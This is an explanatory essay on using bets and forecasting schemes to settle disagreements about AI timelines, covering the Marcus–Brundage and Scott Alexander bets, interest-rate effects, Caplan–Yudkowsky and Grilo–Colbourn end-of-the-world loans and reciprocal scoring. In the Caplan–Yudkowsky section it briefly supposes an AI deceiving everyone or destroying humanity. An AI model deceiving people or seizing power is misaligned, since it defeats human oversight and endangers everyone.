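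Because AI had to meet only two of the tasks, including easy ones was especially risky for Barnett and Besiroglu. If seven tasks each had an independent 25% chance of being met, the chance that AI would meet at least two would be 56%. Real AI tasks are correlated, which changes the figure, but Barnett and Besiroglu still needed nearly every task on the list to be hard.

Two people took the bet. Tomás B. staked $500 against $500 on the 2026 version, and Nathan Helm-Burger staked $1,500 against $500 on the 2030 version. Barnett conceded in March 2023, though he pointed out that month that OpenAI might not have published GPT-4's score on every MMLU subject, so it was unclear whether AI had met even that condition. He said he didn't look forward to years of people declaring victory early. Besiroglu conceded in December. AI later passed the benchmark and mathematics tasks, but three years after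 the offer it still hadn't completed the dishwashing or driving tasks.

The bet revealed little about the dispute that had prompted it. Helm-Burger's stakes implied a 75% chance that AI would meet at least two tasks by 2030. Someone who gave dangerous AI a 30% chance, as the original post did, could reasonably decline those terms. Barnett thought he would probably lose the 2030 version and took it because the odds were good enough. After conceding, he said that his median date for AI scoring very highly on college exams had moved from about 2030 to 2025 over two years. His median for the event he cared about, AI radically transforming human life, had moved from about 2070 to 2047, which was still not a short timeline.

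The original poster explained that AI might become dangerous through its skill at software engineering while self-driving cars and household robots still did not work, because those need a much better understanding of the physical world. Readers noted that AI might be able to do the dishes before anyone bothered to demonstrate it, and that a huge machine full of magnets and foam padding might pass the dish test with hardly any intelligence.

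One reader who wanted the 2030 version asked to cancel the bet if the major AI companies deliberately slowed down. Someone else pointed out that OpenAI had just spent months evaluating GPT-4 before releasing it and asked whether that counted as a deliberate slowdown. The reader wasn't sure. A condition that excludes an unwanted scenario gives the bettors a second event to define. To deal with the long wait, Barnett and Besiroglu offered a series of two-year contracts.

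### Tasks for judges to assess

*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* describes a bet between Gary Marcus, a scientist and prominent sceptic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. They agreed on ten tasks on 30 December 2024, and both agree that AI doing eight of them would be strong evidence that it had achieved the "general" part of artificial general intelligence. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses.

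Some of the tasks are fairly easy to check, such as writing persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases. Three others call for "Pulitzer-caliber" books, "Oscar-caliber" screenplays and "Nobel-caliber" scientific discoveries, all with little or no human involvement. AI can fail at most two tasks, so Brundage can win only if it succeeds at one or more of these three. The result could therefore depend on the tasks that leave the most room for argument. One reader thought these three went well beyond general intelligence and that Marcus had got a good deal.

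A panel of judges approved by both Marcus and Brundage will decide, with broad discretion and months to deliberate if needed. The judges are to ask whether a task is technically feasible at modest cost, which the bettors suggest should mean $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. A task can count even if nobody has attempted it, which avoids the problem with Barnett's dishwashing robot. But the judges then have to decide what someone could have built, which they can't simply look up.

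The bettors have already had to clarify the list. They specified that AI-written obituaries should match the length and quality of those in the *New York Times*. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the task of translating proofs into a form software can check, they narrowed it to proofs that rely on existing formal libraries or on a limited amount of extra reading. They required AI to succeed on 20 papers out of 20 but had not yet set the limit on extra reading.

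The odds are also hard to interpret. They imply a 91% probability that AI will manage eight tasks, but Marcus and Brundage warn readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from them. Both have promised to donate their full stakes whoever wins, so they are betting on who directs $22,000 to charity. The bet won't be settled until after the end of 2027.

### A bet that was won twice

Even a test with a few concrete tasks can cause an argument. In June 2022, the blogger Scott Alexander bet a reader called Vitor $100 that AI would soon be able to combine the parts of a picture correctly, an ability known as compositionality. As he recounts in Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, they chose five prompts, including an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick and a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail. On 1 June 2025, the best available model would produce ten images for each prompt.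 Alexander would win if, for three of the five prompts, at least one image was "correct in every particular". If he and Vitor disagreed, the writer Gwern would judge.

Three months later, Alexander announced in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* that he had won, crediting Google's Imagen with the cat, llama and basketball prompts. Imagen would not draw people, so he replaced them with robots. The last prompt asked for a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball, and he accepted a robot in a little hat as "sort of an attempt" at a farmer. In the same post, he refused to credit an earlier model, DALL-E 2, with a farmer who stood in front of the cathedral instead of inside it.

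Readers objected, and the data-labelling company Surge AI asked ten of its workers to assess the images. Nine of the ten accepted the best cat picture. They split evenly over the llama picture, because some thought the object near the llama's tail was a globe or that the robot was holding the object. None of them thought the robots looked like farmers. Workers also pointed out that in "a man in a factory looking at a cat wearing a top hat", either the man or the cat could be wearing the hat. Surge concluded that the bet should continue, and Alexander agreed to wait.

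The deadline was part of the problem. Alexander's terms described a test on a particular day and did not mention early settlement, whereas the terms of the growth bet specify exactly when one side can win early. His terms also had no rule for robots until he needed one, although he and Vitor agreed to allow them.

A grader's standards can be hard to predict as well. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a 90% chance that an image model would win the bet in 2023 in the judgment of Edwin Chen, who runs Surge. In January 2024, Chen's team judged that two of the five prompts had been met. Human graders can also become unavailable, just as statistical series can be discontinued. Alexander later tried to ask Chen about a newer model, Imagen 3, and got no reply. Alexander scored it three out of five, while the blog post *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* gave it four.

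On 1 June 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o produced acceptable images for all five prompts, each on the first attempt. Gwern ruled that Alexander had won, though he still had to decide whether a ball in a yellowish picture counted as red, and was willing to say it did.

Marcus accepted the verdict but disputed the conclusion Alexander drew from it. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, he argued that companies could have trained their models on the five prompts or on similar examples, because the prompts had been public for years. GPT-4o failed four times in a row when he asked it for a new scene that included a five-legged dog and a three-headed bear. Alexander had also found a longer prompt that it couldn't get quite right, but he thought the remaining gap was one of degree. Vitor lost the $100, but the bet didn't end the argument about whether AI understands how parts make up a whole.

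### Choosing between a proxy and a definition

Economists' statistics, benchmark scores and lists of prompts are proxies, meaning that they stand in for something harder to measure. A simple calculation shows how much of a disagreement a proxy preserves. Let p be someone's probability that AI will have the capability by the deadline. Let h be the chance that AI passes the test if it has the capability, and f the chance that it passes without it. The probability of passing the test is

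hp + f(1 − p).

If two people agree on h and f, the gap between their probabilities for the test is

(h − f) × (the gap between their probabilities for the capability).

Ana gives the capability 50% and Ben gives it 10%. Suppose they agree that the chance of a pass is 80% if the capability exists (h) and 30% if it doesn't (f). Ana's probability of a pass is then 55% and Ben's is 35%, so their 40-point gap shrinks to 20 points. At the midpoint price and with equal wealth, each expects log-growth of about 0.02, compared with 0.087 for Ana and 0.116 for Ben if they could bet on the capability directly. They might reasonably decide that the bet isn't worth the trouble, even though they disagree about the capability as much as before.

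The same formula applies to a panel of judges. If the judges reach the wrong verdict 10% of the time in either direction, h is 90% and f is 10%, and the gap shrinks only to 32 points. Judges who understand the question can therefore be better than a precise but irrelevant number. The formula leaves out disputes, though. Without escrow, a loser who considers the verdict unfair may refuse to pay, and people who expect that won't bet.

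The existing bets have different weaknesses. Alexander's public prompts may have had a high f, since a company could train a model on them without giving it the general ability. The growth bet has a very low f, because little besides AI could plausibly raise US output per person by 15% in a year, but on Moll's view it also has a low h. A win for the fast-growth side would be strong evidence that AI has transformed the economy, while a loss would be much weaker evidence that it can't.

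Some changes can reduce f without making the test much harder to judge. Alexander and Vitor could have agreed on the type of prompt in 2022 and asked a neutral person to write five new prompts of that type on the day of the test. A company could not have trained on those prompts, but the bettors would have had to trust the writer to keep to the agreed difficulty. Bettors can raise h by accepting any of several signs of success, as Barnett and Sanders did by adding energy use, but each extra sign is another way to pass the test by accident, so f is likely to rise too.

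Many forecasts mix measurement with judgement. One of Ren's is about whether, by the end of March 2027, AI agents will be able to complete software tasks that take people at least eight hours, with a 50% success rate. METR's evaluations can provide most of the answer. Another concerns a system that detects violations of the touch-move rule, under which a chess player must move a piece after touching it. The system must miss fewer than 1% of blatant violations, and evaluators or broad public opinion must agree that it is about as reliable as a careful human. People who write exchange contracts on AGI must also decide how much to rely on measurement and how much on judgement, with many more traders ready to argue over the wording.

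Ana and Ben could split their money between two bets with the same deadline, one on a published statistic and one on the verdict of a judge they name at the start. If AI meets the statistical test but the judge decides it lacks the capability, Ana wins the first bet and Ben wins the second. They would then have a specific case to examine instead of arguing about who really won.

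## Getting paid when the milestone is distant or changes the economy

A bettor can be right about AI and still gain little or nothing. The winnings may come so late that a savings account would have paid more, they may buy little of value in an economy that AI has transformed, or AI may have killed everyone who could pay or collect. Someone who expects any of these outcomes has a reason to refuse odds that look generous.

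### Money that earns nothing while it waits

Suppose Ben can trade a contract that pays $1 in seven years, and both sides must hand over their stakes at the start. At 4% interest, 76 cents today grows to $1 in that time, so Ben should not pay more than 76 cents for a "no" contract, even if he is sure that AI will miss the deadline. Buying "no" at 76 cents is the same as selling "yes" at 24 cents, so he has no reason to sell "yes" for less. If all the other traders are just as sure, the "yes" price can stay at 24 cents, and an outsider might think the traders see a 24% chance that AI will meet the deadline.

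With one year left, the same calculation gives 4 cents. The price could therefore fall from 24 cents to 4 over six years, as if traders were becoming more sceptical, even if none of them changed their mind.

Lost interest can also prevent a bet between people who really disagree. For each contract, Ana and Ben put up $1 between them. If her probability is p and his is q, she expects an average payout of p dollars and he expects 1 − q, which add up to 1 + (p − q). Invested elsewhere at an interest rate r, the same dollar would grow to (1 + r)^T in T years. Some price suits both of them only if

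p − q > (1 + r)^T − 1.

The gap between their probabilities must be larger than the interest they give up. At 4%, the smallest gap worth betting on grows quickly:

| Years until the bet settles | Smallest gap worth betting on |
|---|---|
| 2 | 8 percentage points |
| 4 | 17 points |
| 7 | 32 points |
| 10 | 48 points |
| 15 | 80 points |
| 18 | More than 100 points |

Ana and Ben are 40 points apart, so they could still bet over seven years, at a price between 32 and 38 cents, but not over nine. Over 18 years, even two people certain of opposite answers would both do better to leave their money in the bank. That rules out a bet of this kind on AGI by 2050, the LEAP experts' median date.

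The remedy is to invest the stakes and give the winner the returns as well. If the investment pays as much as the bettors could earn elsewhere, any gap between their probabilities is enough to make the bet worthwhile. But people who expect an AI boom may want more than a savings account offers. If both could earn 10% a year in shares and the account holding their stakes pays 4%, their probabilities still need to differ by 48 percentage points for a seven-year bet. The bettors on US growth avoided the problem by keeping their money until the end, so they have to trust each other to pay.

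### What a dollar is worth after the milestone

Interest affects both sides of a bet. A change in the value of money can affect only one of them, because it may depend on whether AI reaches the milestone. Let k be the value to Ana of a dollar if AI has reached the milestone, compared with a dollar if it has not. In a small bet at price m, she stands to win 1 − m dollars worth k each, or to lose m dollars at full value. She should buy "yes" if

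pk(1 − m) > (1 − p)m,

which means that the price must be below

pk / (pk + 1 − p).

Ana bets at her real odds multiplied by k. If she thinks the milestone is 50% likely and a dollar will be worth a quarter as much afterwards (k = 1/4), her odds fall from 1:1 to 1:4, so she bets as if the probability were 20%.

Even without a currency collapse, the value would be one quarter if Ana became four times as rich and her relative risk aversion were 1, or twice as rich and it were 2. Bryan Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes a bet to which this applies. Caplan, an economist, doubts that AI will do anything dramatic soon. Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, suspects that it will transform the world economy but is undecided whether the result will be good or bad. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if one of several things happens by the end of 2044, such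 as real world output reaching at least four times an earlier level. At 4% interest, $5,000 at the end of 2044 is worth about $2,470 in December 2026. If Karnofsky's own income has quadrupled by the end of 2044 and his risk aversion is 1, the prize is worth only about $620 to him now.

The change in value also distorts the price. Suppose Ana and Ben both think a dollar will be worth a quarter as much after the milestone. Ben gives the milestone a 10% chance, but he would pay at most 2.7 cents for a contract that pays $1 if it happens. The midpoint between his price and Ana's is 11 cents, even though their probabilities average 30%.

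For some people, money will be worth more after the milestone. Suppose Ben is a programmer who would lose half his income if AI reached it. With a risk aversion of 2, a dollar would then be worth four times as much to him, so he bets as if his 10% were 31%. Ana owns shares in AI companies, and the milestone would quadruple her wealth, so with a risk aversion of 1 she bets as if her 50% were 20%. At 25 cents, Ben would now buy "yes" from Ana, and each would be insuring against the outcome that leaves them poorer. If AI reaches the milestone, Ben will collect the money even though Ana's forecast was better.

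Risk aversion alone could make someone bet less, but it could not make them switch sides. The changing value of money can make them switch, and it breaks the connection Soklakov draws between accurate beliefs and profits. An observer could correct for it by dividing each person's betting odds by k, but would have to know what each person owns, how they earn a living and how cautious they are.

A person's career choice can also leave them with less money to bet. In *A bet for Samo Burja*, a former machine learning engineer who left a well-paid job to work on AI safety describes the lost income as a bet already made. Burja thinks AGI is perhaps 20 to 50 years away. The engineer offers to pay him $1,000 if it doesn't arrive within five years, in return for $100 if it does. Those odds imply a 91% probability that it will. The stake is small because the engineer can't afford more.

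### Paying the believer first

If the milestone is a disaster that kills everyone, a dollar afterwards is worth nothing and k is zero. Ana would refuse to buy "yes" at any price, even if she were almost certain the disaster would happen. The forum post *Betting on bad futures* reports a solution that the economist Garett Jones proposed in 2012. The person who expects the disaster gets the money at the start, while they can still enjoy it, and pays back a larger sum if the disaster doesn't happen.

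This is a loan that nobody can collect after a disaster. Suppose Ben pays Ana $100 now and she owes him X dollars in five years if humanity survives. Ben could have invested the $100 at 4% and had $121.67. If he thinks the probability of disaster is q, he should agree only if

(1 − q)X ≥ 121.67.

Ana also compares the repayment with $121.67, since that is what $100 now is worth in five years' time. If her probability of disaster is p, she should agree only if

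(1 − p)X ≤ 121.67.

If q is 1% and p is 50%, Ben needs a repayment of at least $123 and Ana will pay at most $243, so any amount in between suits both. At $183, for example, Ben values the promised repayment at $149 in today's money, and Ana values it at $75.

Ana gains only if she uses the $100 before the disaster. If she leaves it in the bank and humanity survives, she has $121.67 and a larger debt. If humanity doesn't survive, she can't use the money. She could spend it on herself or give it to people trying to prevent the disaster.

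A bank also can't collect on a loan if the world ends, which limits how much the terms of such a bet reveal about the bettors' probabilities. If a bank will lend Ana $100 at 8%, she would owe it $147 after five years, so she should never promise Ben more than that. Someone who thought disaster was 90% likely could in theory promise $1,217, but with access to the same loan would also stop at $147. If Ana can borrow at 4%, she will promise at most $121.67, which is below Ben's minimum of $123, so they can't agree on a bet even though their probabilities of disaster are 49 percentage points apart.

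### The end-of-the-world bets

Caplan (2017) made the best-known bet of this kind with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who fears that AI will soon destroy humanity. Caplan paid him $100 up front. Yudkowsky will pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI that doesn't share human values ends the world before 1 January 2030.

The detailed terms in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* mostly define what counts as the end of the world. The world has not ended if any biological humans are still living on the surface of the Earth, or if everything looks normal, even though a clever AI might be deceiving everyone. Caplan also technically wins if somebody deliberately uses an AI under their control to end the world, but he could not collect. Caplan's heirs can claim the money if he dies in the ordinary way, but Yudkowsky's heir owes it only after inheriting more than $200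 from Yudkowsky.

Doubling money in 13 years takes a return of about 5.5% a year above inflation, so Caplan regards the bet as mainly a prediction that real interest rates will stay below that level. The implied probability of disaster also depends on the interest rate. If safe investments return 2% above inflation, the bet is fair at a 35% probability of disaster. At 4% the figure falls to 17%, and at 5.5% to zero. Yudkowsky's acceptance therefore gives only a vague idea of how likely he thought disaster was. He also had another motive, which the terms required Caplan to announce. He wanted the world to survive and was trying to exploit Caplan's perfect public betting record.

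The second well-known bet is larger. Vasco Grilo had given 78% of his donations to a fund that mainly supports AI safety, but had come to think animal welfare was a better use of the money. He put the chance of human extinction at about one in ten million a year, and hoped to increase his donations to animal welfare by betting with someone very worried about AI. Greg Colbourn had told him that AGI was zero to five years away and had about a 90% chance of causing a disaster. Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they must pay €20,000 in January 2028, adjusted for US inflation, to Grilo or an organisation he chooses (Grilo, 2024, *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*).

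Grilo keeps his savings in a global share fund and assumed it would return 5% a year above inflation. Over the 3.67 years of the bet, €10,000 would have grown to about €12,000, so he needed to receive at least 60% of the promised €20,000 on average. At the same rate of return, the terms suited Colbourn, the borrower, only if Colbourn thought the chance of disaster by the end of the bet was above 40%. In the comments, Colbourn put the chance of doom at about 60% overall, and the chance of getting through the next five years at about 50%.

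Several readers thought Colbourn had still made a bad bet, because he could have borrowed €10,000 and repaid about €15,000. He replied that banks refused to lend to him because he had no stable income. He could borrow against his cryptocurrency at about 10%, but feared the rate might rise above 15%. Even at 15%, however, he would have owed about €16,700 after 3.67 years, less than he promised Grilo.

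Colbourn said he accepted mainly to show how serious he was about the danger, and he thought the bet would be worthwhile if the attention persuaded even one more person. He also expected his risky investments to more than double if humanity survived, and thought PauseAI could do much more good with money in 2024 than with twice as much in 2028. One reader objected that bets made for publicity make it harder to tell what people believe. The objection seems right about the odds, because Colbourn would have preferred five years to repay and accepted a shorter deadline so that a bet of this kind would happen at all.

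Colbourn has made at least two similar deals since. In March 2025, bruce (2025), in *Legal template for conditional gift deed as an alternative to wagers*, announced a donation of $5,000 to PauseAI's American branch. In return, Colbourn promised $3,125 in July 2026 and $4,375 in January 2028, both adjusted for inflation. He owes each payment only if more than a billion people are alive when it is due. The return is about 20% a year, close to the 21% in Grilo's bet.

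*Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) describes the other deal, in which Caplan paid Colbourn $250 for a promise of $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world hasn't ended by 1 January 2030. Caplan thinks these terms are much better for him than the ones he got from Yudkowsky, since he will double his money in less than four years. He adds that a believer should think they are worse for him, because AI has advanced faster since 2017 than most people expected.

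None of these bets directly tests a timeline. Colbourn loses if AI far surpasses human beings in 2027 and nobody dies. A person who expects safe AGI within two years therefore has no reason to take his side, while a person who thinks AGI is 20 years away can take Caplan's. Inferring a timeline from a disaster bet requires knowing how likely each bettor thinks disaster is once AGI exists. Colbourn gave a figure of 90%, so for him a 45% chance of disaster by the deadline would imply a 50% chance of AGI by then. For a bettor whose figure was 50%, the same chance of disaster would imply a 90% chance of AGI.

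### Whether the believer will repay

Grilo thought extinction was so unlikely that nearly all his risk came from Colbourn. With d as the probability that a surviving borrower fails to pay, the lender's condition becomes

(1 − q)(1 − d)X ≥ 121.67.

In the five-year example, a 10% chance of default raises Ben's minimum from $123 to $137. A 50% chance raises it to $246, which is more than Ana will pay if she means to keep her promise.

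Structuring the bet as a loan makes default more likely because it gives all the money to the person who expects not to need savings. Ana benefits only by spending the $100, and if she is sincere, she may be spending the rest of her savings too. If humanity survives, she will owe money when she has the least. A reader of Grilo's post wondered why a believer would repay if AI still seemed about to kill everyone, since the money might help prevent that. Grilo answered that he expected the risk to look much the same in 2028, so Colbourn would have no new reason to default.

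Collateral helps with ordinary loans but works badly for this kind of bet. If Ana has to put $243 into escrow to receive $100, she has less money to use before the disaster than she had without the bet. Readers made this point when Colbourn considered locking up part of his wealth. Cryptocurrency contracts would have required even more collateral, in case prices fell. A house would be better, because Ana could live in it while it secured the debt. But someone who had consulted a lawyer told Colbourn that a court would probably not enforce such a contract.

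In practice he has relied on his reputation, which he says is worth more to him than the sums involved. He has offered to bet up to $250,000, and says he could sell a rental house to pay. That may satisfy people who know him, though he admits he can't expect strangers to take his word. Grilo was reassured that Colbourn had an altruistic motive and that the €10,000 went to an organisation, and expected to receive 90% of the benefits, well above the 60% he needed.

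The deal with bruce uses a deed, a formal document in which Colbourn promises a gift on the condition that enough people are alive. This is meant to make the promise easier to enforce than a wager, though bruce warns that this is not guaranteed. Paying in two instalments also limits the damage from a default, because the lender finds out after 16 months whether the borrower is keeping to the agreement. The post suggests that people could specify the amounts in index fund shares instead of cash, which would compensate the lender for missing a stock market boom.

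### What a refusal to bet shows

Soklakov claims that a refusal to trade shows that a disagreement is either too small to compete with other investments or not genuine. Grilo has tested a version of this claim by repeatedly offering bets to people with short timelines. *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?* (Grilo, 2025) offers an even bet of $10,000, adjusted for inflation. Grilo would pay if a question on the forecasting platform Metaculus established that superintelligent AI had arrived by the end of 2028, and he would collect if it did not. The question requires AI that can do anything a human could do in 2021 at least as well as the best humans, including sport and cooking. No money would change hands if Metaculus settled the question ambiguously.

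Grilo also wrote to prominent people who worry about AI, without success. He thought the most likely explanation was that they "do not actually believe in short AI timelines". Those who replied gave other reasons.

In *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, Nikola (2024) expected AGI by 2027 and superintelligence by about mid-2029. Grilo first offered Nikola a bet with a mid-2029 deadline. Nikola declined, unsure whether people would be alive after superintelligence, what money would be worth, whether property rights would survive and whether anyone would honour agreements. Nikola also declined because they thought people working on AI safety should avoid debt, since they might need security clearances. In January 2025, Grilo proposed an even bet with a deadline at the end of 2029, six months after Nikola's median for superintelligence.

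A later deadline can compensate for winnings being worth less. At even odds, a believer should accept if pk is greater than 1 − p, where p is the probability of winning and k is the expected value of a dollar won relative to a dollar lost. Grilo gives the example of someone who thinks superintelligence is 60% likely by the deadline and that the loser would pay 80% of the time if it arrived, but always if it did not. That person expects to gain 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.4, or 8% of the stake. But six extra months may not be enough. If they raised Nikola's probability from 50% to 55%, the bet would be worth taking only if a dollar after superintelligence were worth at least 82 cents. If it were worth 25 cents, the probability would have to be above 80%.

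Grilo accepts that no deadline will work for people who are pessimistic enough about being paid. That concession undermines his explanation, because many people with short timelines are this pessimistic. Nikola had also led workshops on how to live with a three-year timeline and was telling readers to skip career steps that would take too long, which is consistent with a sincere belief. By November 2025 Nikola's forecast for AGI had moved to about 2030, but an edit to *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* dated 17 November 2026 puts the median back at around the end of 2027.

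A commenter called Pivocajs complained that the even bet offered a choice between being dead with $10,000 and being alive and owing $10,000. Pivocajs suggested that Grilo pay $10,000 at the start, and would have refused to repay $20,000 in January 2029 but would have begun to consider $15,000. At 4% interest, repaying $20,000 is fair if the probability of disaster is 42%, and repaying $15,000 is fair if it is 22%. If fear of disaster were the only consideration, Pivocajs's own estimate would probably lie between the two. Grilo therefore learned much more from these terms than from Pivocajs's rejection of the even bet. However, Pivocajs could have refused to repay $20,000 because a bank loan was cheaper, in which case the real estimate might be higher.

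Other readers objected to the question itself or to putting $10,000 into a bet. One pointed out that the Metaculus question measures the time between a weaker form of AGI and superintelligence, so an unclear definition of the weaker form could spoil the result. Another noted that superintelligence might exist in 2027 but go unrecognised until 2030, in which case Grilo would win despite being wrong. A third asked why anyone worried about AI would bet the money instead of donating it to AI safety. Grilo replied that the winner could donate the winnings. But donors with short timelines usually think money is most useful before AGI arrives, and the even bet would pay them only afterwards.

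Soklakov's wording covers the donor, who has a better use for the money, but "not large enough" then describes the donor's alternatives rather than the gap between two probabilities. His conclusion also doesn't cover people who expect to win but not to collect. His model assumes that, apart from the bet's effect on the bettor's wealth, a dollar has the same value whatever the result of the experiment. That assumption is reasonable for Maggie and Bob's experiment but not for superintelligence.

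The more often sincere people refuse to bet, the less a refusal should change an observer's mind. Suppose the observer thinks there is a 50% chance that someone who claims a short timeline is sincere, and that insincere people always refuse. If sincere people refuse 90% of the time, a refusal lowers that chance only to 47%. If they refuse 20% of the time, it lowers it to 17%. Given the problems with payment, Grilo's even bet is closer to the first case. An acceptance would be far stronger evidence, since only sincere people accept in this example.

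Caplan's argument is better than Grilo's because it doesn't depend on anyone taking a particular bet. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, he says he has never met an AI doomer who claims to be borrowing heavily to enjoy the final years. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance of disaster within five years should be willing to borrow at up to 19% a year, if they have a good use for the money.

Whether pessimists should borrow heavily depends on their savings. For example, someone with a risk aversion of 1 might be planning for two five-year periods, with a 50% chance of living to see the second. If they live on savings, they should spend two-thirds of the money in the first period instead of half, and they don't need a loan. If they have no savings and expect steady pay, they should borrow about one year's pay at 4%. So the lack of borrowing by people with secure jobs and little savings is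 some evidence that they aren't extremely pessimistic, but it is no evidence against short timelines among people who expect to survive.

One reader answered Grilo with a counter-offer that avoided most of the payment problems. Grilo would pay $50,000 at once, and the reader would return $75,000 if AI could not automate the job of a typical senior software engineer by 2031. The reader chose this milestone because it might come early enough for people to intervene. This time Grilo, the sceptic, declined, because the sum was a large part of his savings and he expected shares to return about 10% a year, which would turn $50,000 into $84,000 over the bet's five and a half years. He also agreed that AI would largely automate software engineering by 2031, but doubted that this would lead to explosive growth.

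In this case, Soklakov's second explanation was partly right. The two had seemed to disagree about when AI would reach a certain level of ability, but much of their disagreement was about what would happen to the economy afterwards. Grilo did find someone to bet with when he chose an economic event that would leave money useful and both bettors alive. In May 2025, the superforecaster David Manheim bet $1,000 against Grilo's $2,000 that US unemployment would reach at least 8% in 2027.

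## Paying out on later forecasts when no date can be fixed

Suppose Ana and Ben bet on whether, by 2060, AI will have changed human life as much as the Industrial Revolution did. They may have to wait more than thirty years and then argue about the answer. They could settle sooner by basing the payment on a later forecast, made when more is known. Futures traders similarly settle gains and losses every day at the market price instead of waiting for delivery. *Save 2050* (2026), which proposes a platform for very long-range predictions, draws this comparison and recommends scoring forecasts at intervals against the consensus of future forecasters.

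### Rolling two-year contracts

Besiroglu (2022), in *Tamay's Shortform*, sketched a procedure for two people, using rounds of five years. A few weeks later, he and Barnett offered two-year rounds as an option in their bet on a basket of AI tasks. With two-year rounds, it could work like this:

1. Ana and Ben agree on a price and a number of contracts.
2. After two years, each tells a trusted intermediary their current probability, and the intermediary announces both at once.
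3. Each contract pays the average of the two probabilities, instead of $1 or nothing.
4. Each person must accept a further bet at the probability they reported, and the other person chooses the side.
5. They start another round at the new average, unless one of them backs out or the answer is already clear.

Suppose they trade 1,000 contracts at 30 cents, the midpoint between Ana's 50% and Ben's 10%. AI then advances quickly for two years and slowly for the next two:

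| | Ana reports | Ben reports | Average | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 10% | 30% | None |
| After two years | 60% | 20% | 40% | Ben pays Ana $100 |
| After four years | 45% | 11% | 28% | Ana pays Ben $120 |

Leaving aside the further bets, Ben is $20 ahead after four years, which is 1,000 times the fall in the price from 30 to 28 cents. The payments always add up in this way if the number of contracts stays the same. If the milestone became obvious during the next round, Ana would receive $720, leaving her $700 ahead. She would have won the same amount from a single ordinary bet at 30 cents.

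Each person's expected gain depends on whether they think the other will change their mind. If Ana thinks Ben will stay at 10% whatever happens, she expects the average to stay at 30% and the contract to earn her nothing. If each expects the other to move 10 points closer in two years, each expects to gain 5 cents per contract. Together they expect to gain 10 cents for each dollar they put up, only slightly more than the 8 cents of interest that dollar could earn over the two years at 4% a year.

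### Keeping the reports honest

The bettors' own reports determine the payment, so they have a reason to exaggerate. Suppose that after two years Ana believes the probability is 60% but claims it is 80%. The average rises from 40% to 50%, and Ben owes her $200 instead of $100. The further bets are meant to prevent this by letting Ben make her buy contracts at 80 cents that she thinks are worth 60. If he sells her 500 of them, she expects to lose $100, which cancels her gain from exaggerating. The further bets must therefore be more than half the size of the original one to make exaggeration unprofitable.

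Larger further bets can tempt Ana to lie in the opposite direction. Suppose they cover 1,000 contracts, and she is sure that Ben will sell at any price above 20 cents. If she claims 40%, she gives up $100 of the settlement but expects to gain $200 by buying contracts at 40 cents that she values at 60. The lie would hurt her only if Ben had become more optimistic than 40% and chose to buy from her instead. So reporting honestly can be her best choice only if she is unsure whether he will buy or sell. Besiroglu claimed only that bettors would report "approximately" truthfully.

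A commenter pointed out that bettors could also undo the forced bets by taking the other side of a similar bet elsewhere, and Besiroglu agreed. Kokotajlo asked whether bettors would have to accept further bets from anyone. Besiroglu meant only bets from the original opponent, since having to trade with the public would be "quite the commitment".

Another commenter, Dagon, doubted that the two sides would converge. Bettors often think their opponents are weighing the evidence badly, and Dagon saw no reason to expect such an opponent to get closer to the truth on a question that nobody can test soon. Dagon recommended finding short-term events that the bettors' models predict differently.

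The starting price can also produce payments without any new evidence. If Ana had bought at 15 cents and neither person changed their mind, the average would still be 30%, and Ben would owe her $150. Besiroglu replied, correctly, that a bettor who gets good odds expects to gain from any bet. But in an ordinary bet the event still determines who wins, whereas here an observer who sees Ben pay Ana could wrongly conclude that the evidence had moved in her favour.

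### Predicting another group's forecast

Ana and Ben would have less control over the settlement if it depended on other people's forecasts. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing forecasters with strong records into two groups that cannot communicate. Each person earns more the closer their forecast is to the other group's median. Nobody has to wait for the event, so the organisers can ask about the distant future or about policies that no government has tried.

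Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains why this might produce honest forecasts. If each forecaster expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer becomes the Schelling point, the answer people choose when they need to match without talking to each other.

However, forecasters can also give matching answers without doing the research. In an example from Karger and colleagues, three forecasters estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize if their numbers agree. They could all do the research and say 500 million, or all skip it and say zero. Skipping the research stops working if everyone knows that at least one of the three always does it, and they all expect careful researchers to reach the same answer.

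Their more general model gives each forecaster an unbiased estimate x of the true value θ. More effort, e, makes the estimate more precise. A forecaster who submits f has utility

−α(f − θ)² − π(f − f̄)² − C(e),

where f̄ is the average of everyone's forecasts, α is how much the person cares about the truth, π is the size of the prize for matching and C(e) is the cost of the effort. The best forecast is a weighted average of what the person expects θ and f̄ to be. Since everyone's estimate is unbiased, x is the best guess at both, so the forecaster submits x. A larger prize also makes it worth working harder for a precise estimate.

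Forecasters may still leave out something they think the other group doesn't know. Large groups reduce this problem. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a piece of information, the chance that all of them miss it is about 0.5%.

Karger and colleagues tested the method on 1,284 people, who forecast in early June 2021 what ten quantities would be on 30 June, including COVID cases, oil prices and the temperature in New York. They randomly assigned people to three groups. The first competed for prizes for matching the real outcomes, the second competed for prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters, and the third entered a lottery that ignored accuracy. The groups' median errors were −0.53, −0.52 and −0.34, in that order, on a scale where lower is better. The difference between the first two could easily have been due to chance. On a second measure, which used the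 whole range of each forecast, the group matching the panel did slightly worse than the group matching real outcomes (−0.51 against −0.61).

This is good evidence that predicting a skilled panel's forecasts can motivate people as much as predicting the event itself. It is weaker evidence about AI timelines, because the outcomes were less than a month away and the superforecasters on the panel were competing to predict them accurately. For a forecast of AI in 2060, organisers would have to reward the panel in some other way.

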